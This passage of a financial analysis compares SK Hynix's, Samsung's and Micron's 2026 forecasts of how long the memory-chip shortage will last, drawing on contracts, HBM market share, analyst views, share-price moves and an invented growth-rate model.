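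Electric-car battery makers had also signed large long-term contracts, but LG Energy Solution's 9.6 trillion won agreement with Ford ended early when demand for electric cars slowed (박, 2026, *배터리의 LTA와 무엇이 다른가…AI가 바꾼 메모리 공급계약*). Noh Geun-chang, head of research at Hyundai Motor Securities, thought memory was different because demand for memory depends on technology companies' data-centre plans rather than on consumers.

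Such plans can also change quickly. Cloud providers' purchases fell sharply after the 2018 boom, and Chinese providers cut their orders in November 2026. The better argument for memory contracts is that the largest American customers have the money to pay what they owe and will need the same few suppliers again.

Han Dong-hee, an analyst at SK Securities, expected the contracts to raise memory makers' profits in bad years rather than in the best ones, and investors to value the companies differently as a result. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business* (Hsiao, 2026) similarly describes an industry moving away from boom and bust, though only "for now". Memory makers would benefit if investors agreed, because a steady profit is worth more than an equally large one that may vanish in two years.

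### SK Hynix's dealings with its shareholders

SK Hynix depends on the memory market more than Samsung does. Besides DRAM and NAND, it has only small contract chipmaking subsidiaries, so it has no other large business to support it in a slump. In the third quarter, its operating profit was 80% of its revenue.

SK Hynix listed on Nasdaq on 10 July 2026. It sold 177.9 million depositary receipts at $149 each, with ten receipts representing one Seoul-listed share, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026). The sale raised $26.5 billion, about 40 trillion won, and investors ordered more than seven times the number of receipts available. Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, thought SK Hynix and its bankers saw "excessive valuations" and wanted to take advantage of them, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's memory chipmaker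 makes debut on Nasdaq, riding U.S. AI frenzy* (2026).

Hayes's remark is an outsider's opinion about a motive. The timing does little to support it as an explanation of the 2030 forecast, because SK Hynix began making forecasts for 2030 and beyond in late July, after it had sold the shares.

A second share sale was still possible until October. Solidigm, the American NAND subsidiary that SK Hynix created after buying Intel's flash business, was considering its own stock market listing to help pay for a new American fab. Reports suggested a value of up to $150 billion (Kang, 2026, *SK hynix halts review of Solidigm's US stock market listing*). The plan worried some SK Hynix shareholders, who would have had to share Solidigm's profits with new investors.

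On 23 October, five days before the earnings call, Solidigm dropped its plan for a U.S. listing. SK Hynix said a flotation would have eased its investment burden and left it more money for shareholders, but cited market conditions and the trend in share prices, according to Morningstar's *SK Hynix Shelves Plans for U.S. Listing of Memory-Chip Unit Solidigm* (2026). The decision is consistent with a sincere forecast, because managers who expected a shortage through 2030 would not want to sell part of Solidigm while investors were pessimistic. But low share prices had just kept the company from raising money this way, which also gave it a new reason to use the forecast to make investors less pessimistic.

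On the same call, SK Hynix said it would return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, including at least 30 trillion won in dividends and at least 60 trillion won in share buybacks. It will cancel the shares it buys, so each remaining share will represent a larger part of the company. Management said it considered the shares undervalued, according to 东方财富网's transcript.

The purchases include a 40 trillion won programme that SK Hynix announced in August and completed the week before the call. Within three months, the company had spent about as much on its own shares as it raised by selling new ones in July. Because the share price had fallen since then, it probably bought back more shares than it had issued, which was a good trade for existing shareholders regardless of what management believed about 2030.

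Ganglani attributes much of the money for the returns to gains on SK Hynix's stake in Kioxia, the Japanese NAND maker. The first special dividend from those gains was 10,000 won a share, or roughly 7 trillion won, and more will follow at the end of the year. Unless the final payment is very large, most of the 100 trillion won will come from selling memory.

SK Hynix's share buybacks complicate the suspicion that it wanted to talk up its share price. The board approved another 20 trillion won of purchases on 28 October, and any rise in the share price from the forecast would make these more expensive. But about 10 trillion won of the shares will go towards pay for executives and employees, who gain when the price rises. The company therefore had reasons to welcome both a high and a low share price, though these don't show what management expected.

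### Samsung as a seller and buyer of memory

Samsung also makes phones, televisions and household appliances, which need memory. Judging by its third-quarter results, this probably does little to make it less keen on a long shortage.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue, trillion won | Operating profit, trillion won | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 104.6 | 83.3 | 80% |
| Samsung, chip division | 147.1 | 106.5 | 72% |
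| Samsung, device division | 52.1 | −0.8 | −2% |
| Samsung, whole company | 195.3 | 107.4 | 55% |

The chip division earned about 99% of Samsung's operating profit. Memory earned more than the whole division because Samsung's processor design and contract chipmaking businesses lost an estimated 1.5 trillion won combined, 고 reports. On that estimate, memory's margin was about 77%, close to SK Hynix's.

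Samsung's device division lost 0.8 trillion won, according to *삼성전자 DX, 두 분기 연속 적자…스마트폰 6천억원·가전 2천억원 손실* (박, 2026). Phones and network equipment accounted for 0.6 trillion won of the loss, and televisions and appliances for the rest. Samsung blamed the cost of memory, raw materials and shipping. Park Soon-cheol, its chief financial officer, expected costs to hurt the division in 2027 too.

Samsung's mobile division made its first loss a quarter earlier, in the three months to June, as Dent (2026) reported on 30 July in *Samsung's mobile division posts first-ever loss due to soaring memory prices*. The third quarter brought a second loss in a row, as 남궁 (2026) reported in October in *MX, 폴더블로 적자폭 축소*. That loss was slightly smaller because new folding phones sold well.

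Samsung's phone business almost certainly made a loss in the third quarter. Samsung has published only the combined result for phones and networks, but network equipment had revenue of just 0.4 trillion won, and the network business would have had to lose more than that for the phone business to break even.

Much of what Samsung's phone business pays for memory goes to the company's chip division. The chip and device divisions have a combined revenue of 199.2 trillion won, which is more than the company's total because the total excludes sales between divisions. When memory prices rise, these internal sales shift profit from the phone business to the chip division. Samsung as a whole loses only if customers buy fewer phones, or if it has to buy memory from other makers.

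If cheap memory had turned the device division's loss into a profit of 5 trillion won, Samsung would have gained 5.8 trillion won. A 5.4% fall in the chip division's profit would cancel that gain. Cheap memory would reduce the chip division's profit by far more than that, so the company as a whole benefits from the shortage.

### The contest in HBM

SK Hynix was losing HBM market share to Samsung when it gave its forecast. Its share of HBM revenue fell from 58% in the first quarter to 50% in the second, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%, according to Counterpoint figures in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) also gives Samsung's share as 33%.

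The investment firm Bernstein then estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Neither company had published those figures. Bernstein worked them out from South Korean export statistics for the province where Samsung packages its HBM and the two where SK Hynix has its main sites.

This method is better at identifying a trend than at identifying the winner of a close quarter. Exports from SK Hynix's provinces almost doubled between August and September, so a delay of a few weeks between shipping the chips and recording the sale could change which company ranks first. Export value per kilogram was about four times as high in Samsung's province as in SK Hynix's. Bernstein took this as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive, though it does not mean that Samsung charged four times as much.

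Samsung's statement does not settle which company leads in HBM. Samsung said it had already reached its goal of an HBM share equal to its share of all DRAM, 권 reports. Its DRAM share was 37.8% in the third quarter. If Samsung had about 38% of HBM and other makers kept their 17% from the second quarter, SK Hynix would still lead with about 45%.

Earlier in the year, problems with the data signals in SK Hynix's HBM4 delayed customers' approval, and the company moved some capacity to conventional DRAM, according to TrendForce. In October SK Hynix said that its HBM4 yields, the share of chips that work, had exceeded the plan and that it had raised its target, according to 권 and 박. The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to supply 41% of HBM bits in 2027 and SK Hynix 39%.

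A supplier that is losing market share has a reason to emphasise how fast the market is growing. If customers want more HBM than all the makers can produce, SK Hynix can lose share and still sell everything it makes. This motive is an inference, and nobody at the company has given it as the reason for the forecast. Belief in a long shortage would also help Samsung, because Nvidia and other customers who fear running short will want a second large supplier.

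Despite the publicity around it, HBM made up only about 14% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in the third quarter and 12% of Samsung's, based on Bernstein's estimates. Both companies now earn more from other DRAM, and both benefit when its prices are high.

### Why Samsung might still stop at 2028

If Samsung had chosen its forecast date to help sell contracts, 2030 would have served it better. Its standard contract signed in 2026 runs to about 2030, so a customer who expects the shortage to last only through 2028 would resist a price floor for the final two years. Samsung was also trying to get most of its 2030 capacity under contract.

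Samsung might have reasons to prefer an earlier date. As the largest maker, it may want to avoid encouraging rivals to build, and its phone business would benefit from cheaper chips. But Samsung has said nothing that supports either explanation, and a company trying to discourage new fabs would have predicted relief after 2028, which Samsung did not do.

Companies also shorten or qualify their forecasts for legal reasons. US law protects companies from many shareholder lawsuits over wrong forecasts if the companies identify them as forecasts and warn of the important risks. In its prospectus, SK Hynix lists recurring oversupply and a slowdown in AI investment among those risks. It also warns about the outside market research it cites: "Forecasts are particularly likely to be inaccurate, especially over long periods of time."

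Legal caution could explain why Samsung attributed its outlook to market research firms, but it explains the difference in dates less well. SK Hynix became subject to American disclosure rules when it listed on Nasdaq in July, while Samsung's shares trade mainly in Seoul. If fear of lawsuits had decided how far ahead each company forecast, SK Hynix would more likely have been the one to stop at 2028.

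Planning horizons are a better explanation for Samsung's choice of date. In July, Kim Jaejune said that the lead time for new memory production "exceeds three years", according to APH Networks' *Samsung Thinks the RAM Crisis Will Only Get Worse Next Year*, which quotes a PCMag report. A project begun then would not produce memory until after the middle of 2029. Samsung can therefore estimate supply in 2028 from fabs already under construction, while supply in 2030 will depend partly on decisions memory makers have not yet made.

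## How analysts, investors and other memory makers see the shortage

Like Samsung, most outside forecasters expect memory to stay scarce into 2028. Those who look further ahead tend to expect the shortage to ease in 2029, when SK Hynix still expects memory to be scarce. Micron has told investors that it cannot see when supply and demand will balance.

### Forecasts made before the October calls

The earliest date came from *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, by Sherri Wang of the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Wang (2026) reported on 21 July that a rally in memory shares had stalled and that investors were asking whether record spending on AI data centres could eventually push DRAM back into oversupply. The article describes a risk that worried investors, and its headline uses "could", so it is weaker than a forecast.

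A photo caption in the article names SK Hynix's Yongin site as a possible source of extra DRAM from 2028. The first Yongin fab should be producing by then, but with only some of its six clean rooms. New fabs are therefore unlikely to cause a glut in 2028 unless AI companies also cut their orders.

The Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell expected relief to begin even sooner, but more gradually. In September, it forecast that the gap between supply and demand would narrow significantly in 2027, because DRAM capacity was growing and demand patterns were shifting (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). It expected the memory market to keep growing through 2028, with a possible pullback in 2029 as new AI applications changed what customers need.

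Sigmaintell's view of 2027 conflicts with the memory makers' forecasts more directly than its view of 2029 does. SK Hynix said in July that 2027 would be the worst year of the shortage, and Samsung expects demand to far exceed supply that year. Part of the conflict may come from whether each side still counts as demand the memory that phone makers have given up because of its price.

Sigmaintell's findings for the last quarter of 2026 fit this explanation. 王 (2026) reported in *三星电子三季度业绩低于预期，股价一度跌超6%* that prices were still rising for memory used in AI servers, but much more slowly for ordinary consumer memory. Sigmaintell described this as a move from an overall shortage to a structural mismatch, in which makers produce too little of some kinds of memory and enough of others. An industry watcher told 王 in late October that retail prices of DDR4 and DDR5 had begun to fall in China, while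 contract prices for server memory held firm. Some small SSD sellers were also undercutting one another.

In *Samsung Electronics* (2026), a July note on Samsung's preliminary second-quarter results, the investment research firm Morningstar predicted that DRAM prices would stay strong into 2028. In its base case, the memory cycle would turn in 2029 because makers would add capacity sharply in 2027 and 2028. Fab opening dates support this timing, since several fabs that open in those two years will have their first full year of output in 2029.

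Morningstar expected near-term AI demand and long-term agreements to keep prices strong into 2028. It estimated that the agreements last three years on average, but Samsung and SK Hynix have since said that five-year contracts are usual. Longer contracts could keep average prices high after 2028. However, a price floor in a contract does this even when memory is plentiful, so high contract prices in 2029 would be weak evidence that the shortage was continuing.

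Sanjeev Rana, head of Korea research at the brokerage CLSA, was more optimistic about the memory makers. In June, Rana expected AI hardware bottlenecks to last several more years, according to *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck* (Lee, 2026). Rana argued that phone and PC makers used to end shortages by putting less memory in each device, but that AI companies cannot do this without making their products noticeably worse. Some of SK Hynix's customers have since moved to shorter HBM stacks, so AI companies have at least some room to economise.

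CLSA also forecast that memory makers' revenue would reach about $1.4 trillion by 2030. That probably implies lower prices than those of autumn 2026, so the forecast may not support the case for a long shortage. World DRAM sales in the third quarter were equivalent to about $770 billion a year. If DRAM demand in bits grows by 19% a year, as Omdia projects, and makers meet it, DRAM alone would bring in more than $1.5 trillion in 2030 at the same prices, whereas CLSA's $1.4 trillion also includes NAND.

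Price forecasts mostly covered a shorter period than shortage forecasts. On 1 October, market trackers expected prices to keep rising into 2027, according to Swain (2026) in *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Outlook | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | CLSA | Bottlenecks for several more years | AI systems need the memory |
| July | Morningstar | Strong DRAM prices into 2028, turn in 2029 | Capacity added in 2027 and 2028 |
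| July | Investors, as reported by Wang | Possible glut by 2028 | Memory makers' expansion |
| September | Sigmaintell | Smaller gap in 2027, possible pullback in 2029 | More DRAM capacity, changing AI applications |

Morningstar and Sigmaintell both point to 2029 as the year the market turns, Morningstar because it expects too much supply and Sigmaintell because it expects demand to change. If both are right, the downturn could be severe, because new fabs would be reaching full output just as customers needed less. If only one is right, the downturn could be milder. For example, fast-growing AI demand could absorb the extra supply that Morningstar expects.

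Neither forecast contradicts Samsung's statement about 2028, but both are hard to reconcile with SK Hynix's claim that demand will exceed supply through 2030, unless the turn in 2029 is brief or affects prices more than availability.

### Micron's outlook

Micron has not named a year for the end of the shortage. In June 2026 it expected the gap between supply and demand to last beyond 2027, and then told investors it had no clear view of when supply would catch up, according to Fortune (2026).

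Micron was more specific on 30 September, when it reported results for fiscal 2026, which had ended on 3 September. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said conditions would be "much tighter in fiscal 2027 and 2028", according to Ehsan (2026), in *Micron Blew Past Estimates*. He was comparing those years with fiscal 2026, as 鲍 (2026) explains in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点*. Because Micron's fiscal years end around the start of September, his forecast did not cover the last four months of 2028.

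Micron expects the industry's DRAM bit shipments to grow by a low-20s percentage in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Mehrotra said that demand was growing faster than supply and that customers kept asking for more. He had no "line of sight" to a balanced market, even counting the clean rooms that other makers plan to build.

Micron makes a stronger claim about 2028 than Samsung does. It expects the shortage to be worse than in 2026, while Samsung said only that supply would still be tight, which would be true even if the shortage had eased a good deal since 2026. But Micron made no claim about 2029 or 2030, so its outlook is compatible with both Korean companies' forecasts. If prices fall in 2029, a maker that cannot see the end of the shortage will also have less to explain than one that has named 2030.

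Micron's contracts extend further than its forecast. It had 26 multi-year agreements by the end of September, up from 16 in July, and customers' deposits and other financial commitments had grown from $18 billion to $32 billion. 鲍 reports that some agreements now run to 2031 because customers wanted assured supply after 2030. Micron expects the 26 agreements to provide more than 35% of its revenue through 2030, so well over half could still depend on other sales.

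Micron's remaining deliveries under these contracts are worth about $150 billion, or about seven months of sales at the $61.5 billion of revenue it forecast for the following quarter. The figure is probably so low because it counts minimum prices, which are far below what customers pay now. The contracts therefore protect Micron against a collapse in demand but do little to guarantee its current profits.

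Mehrotra pointed to self-driving cars and humanoid robots as sources of demand later in the decade. Highly automated cars, which need no human ready to take over, typically need more than 200 gigabytes of memory, according to 鲍. Dividing third-quarter DRAM revenue by the average price gives world output of very roughly 50 billion gigabytes a year. A million such cars would need 0.2 billion gigabytes, or about 0.4% of that. Carmakers would have to sell many millions of these cars a year to noticeably affect the length of the shortage.

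### What people said after the calls

Wang (2026), in the trade press article *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, reported on 30 October that both companies expected shortages to last for years despite higher investment. Wang attributed both outlooks to surging AI demand and to increasingly complex manufacturing, which slowed the arrival of new capacity. This summary was more accurate than the headlines that contrasted 2028 with 2030, because the two companies agreed on the main point.

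Three weeks later, at a conference in Austin, Texas, on 18 November, Micron's chief executive, Mehrotra, repeated that supply would be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (권, 2026, *마이크론 CEO "2027년 물량 75% 판매"…엔비디아와 협력 지속*). Micron had sold 75% of its 2027 output and was discussing 2028 volumes with customers. 권's report includes no comment from Mehrotra on the SK Hynix or Samsung outlook, and no end date for the shortage.

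The moderator asked Mehrotra to imagine that demand for AI chips fell by 10–15% in 2029 and customers threatened to stop doing business with Micron unless it released them from their contracts. Mehrotra said the contracts would hold but did not say whether such a fall was likely.

Other forecasts from research firms are consistent with both Korean companies' dates because they cover too short a period to show which is right. TrendForce forecast in November that the average HBM price would more than double in 2027, which suggests that scarcity will continue that year. Counterpoint expects the main new fabs to start production only in 2028, which implies tight supply until then. Both forecasts are compatible with a shortage that lasts through 2030 and with one that ends sooner.

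### What share prices can show

SK Hynix's shares rose 10.9% on 28 October, the day it gave the 2030 forecast. Investors had several other reasons to buy, so the rise may not mean they believed the forecast. SK Hynix had just announced record profits and its 100 trillion won shareholder return. Ganglani reports that Asian technology shares had also been rising since the day before, after the AI company Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public.

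Samsung's shares rose 9% the same day, although it reported no results, and the KOSPI, South Korea's main share index, rose 6.6%. SK Hynix's shares rose only about two percentage points more than Samsung's. That difference leaves out the effect of the general rally, but it also leaves out much of any reaction to the forecast, because a longer shortage would benefit Samsung too.

The forecast was also not new. In July, SK Hynix's chief executive had talked of a shortage lasting through 2030, according to TechSpot's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027* (2026), and did so again in August. Share prices respond mainly to what investors did not already expect. At most, after a bad autumn for memory shares, investors may have been relieved that SK Hynix had not shortened its forecast.

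Samsung's shares fell on 29 October after the company reported its results. They were down 6.1% at 10:30 a.m., according to 王. At 11:20 a.m. they were down 6.6% and the KOSPI was down 3%, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks down 3% late Thursday morning after weaker-than-expected Samsung earnings* (2026). By early afternoon the drop had narrowed to 5.4%, according to Morningstar's *Samsung Shares Slide Over Investor Disappointment on Delayed Return* (2026). The shares were still about 3% higher than before their rise the previous day.

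Investors are unlikely to have sold Samsung shares because the company named an earlier year than SK Hynix. The shares fell as soon as the market opened, and the remark about 2028 probably came later, in the question-and-answer part of the call. Chen reported that Samsung had already told investors in July that the shortage would persist through 2028.

Analysts and reporters gave other explanations. Samsung's operating profit was slightly below expectations, and its net profit of about 75 trillion won was well below the 89 trillion the market expected, according to 王. Kang Jin-hyuk, an analyst at Shinhan Securities, blamed disappointment over shareholder returns. Samsung expected to return 90–110 trillion won for 2026, about as much as SK Hynix, but put off the details until January. Investors also worried that memory prices were rising more slowly and that AI companies might not keep spending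 so much.

Samsung's shares fell after it announced record profits in both July and October. They fell 9.6% after its preliminary second-quarter results in July, according to Morningstar's note on the company, and 2.4% on 8 October after it estimated a record third-quarter profit. *Record profits fail to impress Samsung investors* (Lee, 2026) reports that by then foreign investors had sold more Samsung shares than they bought for eight trading days in a row. Analysts disagreed about how long the memory boom would last. MS Hwang of Counterpoint attributed the October fall to the difficulty of satisfying a market with such high expectations.

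Longer price movements are a little more informative than those of a single day, and they show that investors had become less optimistic about memory makers in general. Even after rising on 28 October, SK Hynix's shares were below half their mid-year peak. The next morning, Samsung's market value was about 30% below its June peak. In China, CXMT's value fell from more than 4 trillion yuan to less than 3 trillion in about two months to mid-October, according to Yicai, the business news outlet that published 王's report.

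These falls still do not show when the shortage will end. Ignoring tax and interest, one investor could justify SK Hynix's value at the end of October by expecting three more years of profits at the third-quarter rate and then none. Another could justify the same value by expecting lower memory prices but six years of profits at half that rate.

Share prices can also fall while a forecast of scarcity remains correct. In June, CLSA set a target of 540,000 won for Samsung's shares, which traded at 227,250 won on the morning of 29 October. Memory had become more expensive since June and makers still could not meet all orders, so Rana's view of the shortage had held up much better than CLSA's price target.

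Micron's share price on the day of its September results is even less useful as evidence. Ehsan notes that the stock barely moved and ended the regular session flat, but Micron published its results after the close, so the closing price could not reflect them.

### How small differences in growth move the date

Forecasters can agree about most of the market and still give end dates for the shortage that are several years apart. As an invented example, suppose demand for memory is 10% above supply at the end of 2026 and grows by 20% a year. If supply grows by 25% a year, it gains about 4.2% on demand each year, because 1.25 ÷ 1.20 is about 1.042. Supply would need about 2.3 years to make up the 10%, so the shortage would end in spring 2029.

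If supply grows at rate *s* and demand at rate *d*, supply catches up with demand in ln(1.10) ÷ ln((1 + *s*) ÷ (1 + *d*)) years. In the table, demand growth stays at 20% and only supply growth changes.

| Supply growth per year (invented) | Years until the gap closes | Date | Supply compared with demand, end of 2028 | Supply compared with demand, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | Early 2028 | 7% above | 25% above |
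| 25% | 2.3 | Spring 2029 | 1% below | 7% above |
| 22.5% | 4.6 | Mid-2031 | 5% below | 1% below |
| 20% | Never | None | 9% below | 9% below |

With supply growth of 25%, Samsung's forecast for 2028 would be right and SK Hynix's for 2030 wrong. With 22.5%, both would be right, and the shortage would end more than two years later than with 25%. With 30%, there would be a small glut by the end of 2028, as the investors in Wang's July article feared.

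The result is just as sensitive to demand, and few analysts would claim to know AI companies' demand for memory in 2029 to within two percentage points. If supply grows by 25% and demand by 18%, the gap closes in August 2028, but if demand grows by 22%, it closes around the start of December 2030.

The makers' own supply forecasts differ by about this much. SK Hynix expects the DRAM that customers can get to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027, while Micron expects growth in the low 20s in 2027 and 2028. If the example uses 25% for SK Hynix and 22% for Micron, the difference would barely affect a single year's sales, but the shortage would end in spring 2029 with SK Hynix's figure and in autumn 2032 with Micron's.

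When the shortage ends also depends on the size of the gap at the start, which outsiders can only estimate. If supply grows by 25% a year and demand by 20%, a gap of 5% closes in early 2028, but one of 20% lasts until mid-2031. Rana said in June that Samsung and SK Hynix could meet only 60% of customers' demand. That would put demand 67% above supply, and supply would take about 12 and a half years to catch up at these growth rates. Customers often request more than they need during a shortage, so much of that unmet demand would probably disappear once they could get memory easily.

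Real supply and demand also grow less smoothly than in the example. A new fab can add very little supply one year and a lot the next. The shortage could last longer if orders from phone and PC makers recover, but supply could catch up within a few months if cloud providers with large stocks of memory cut their orders.
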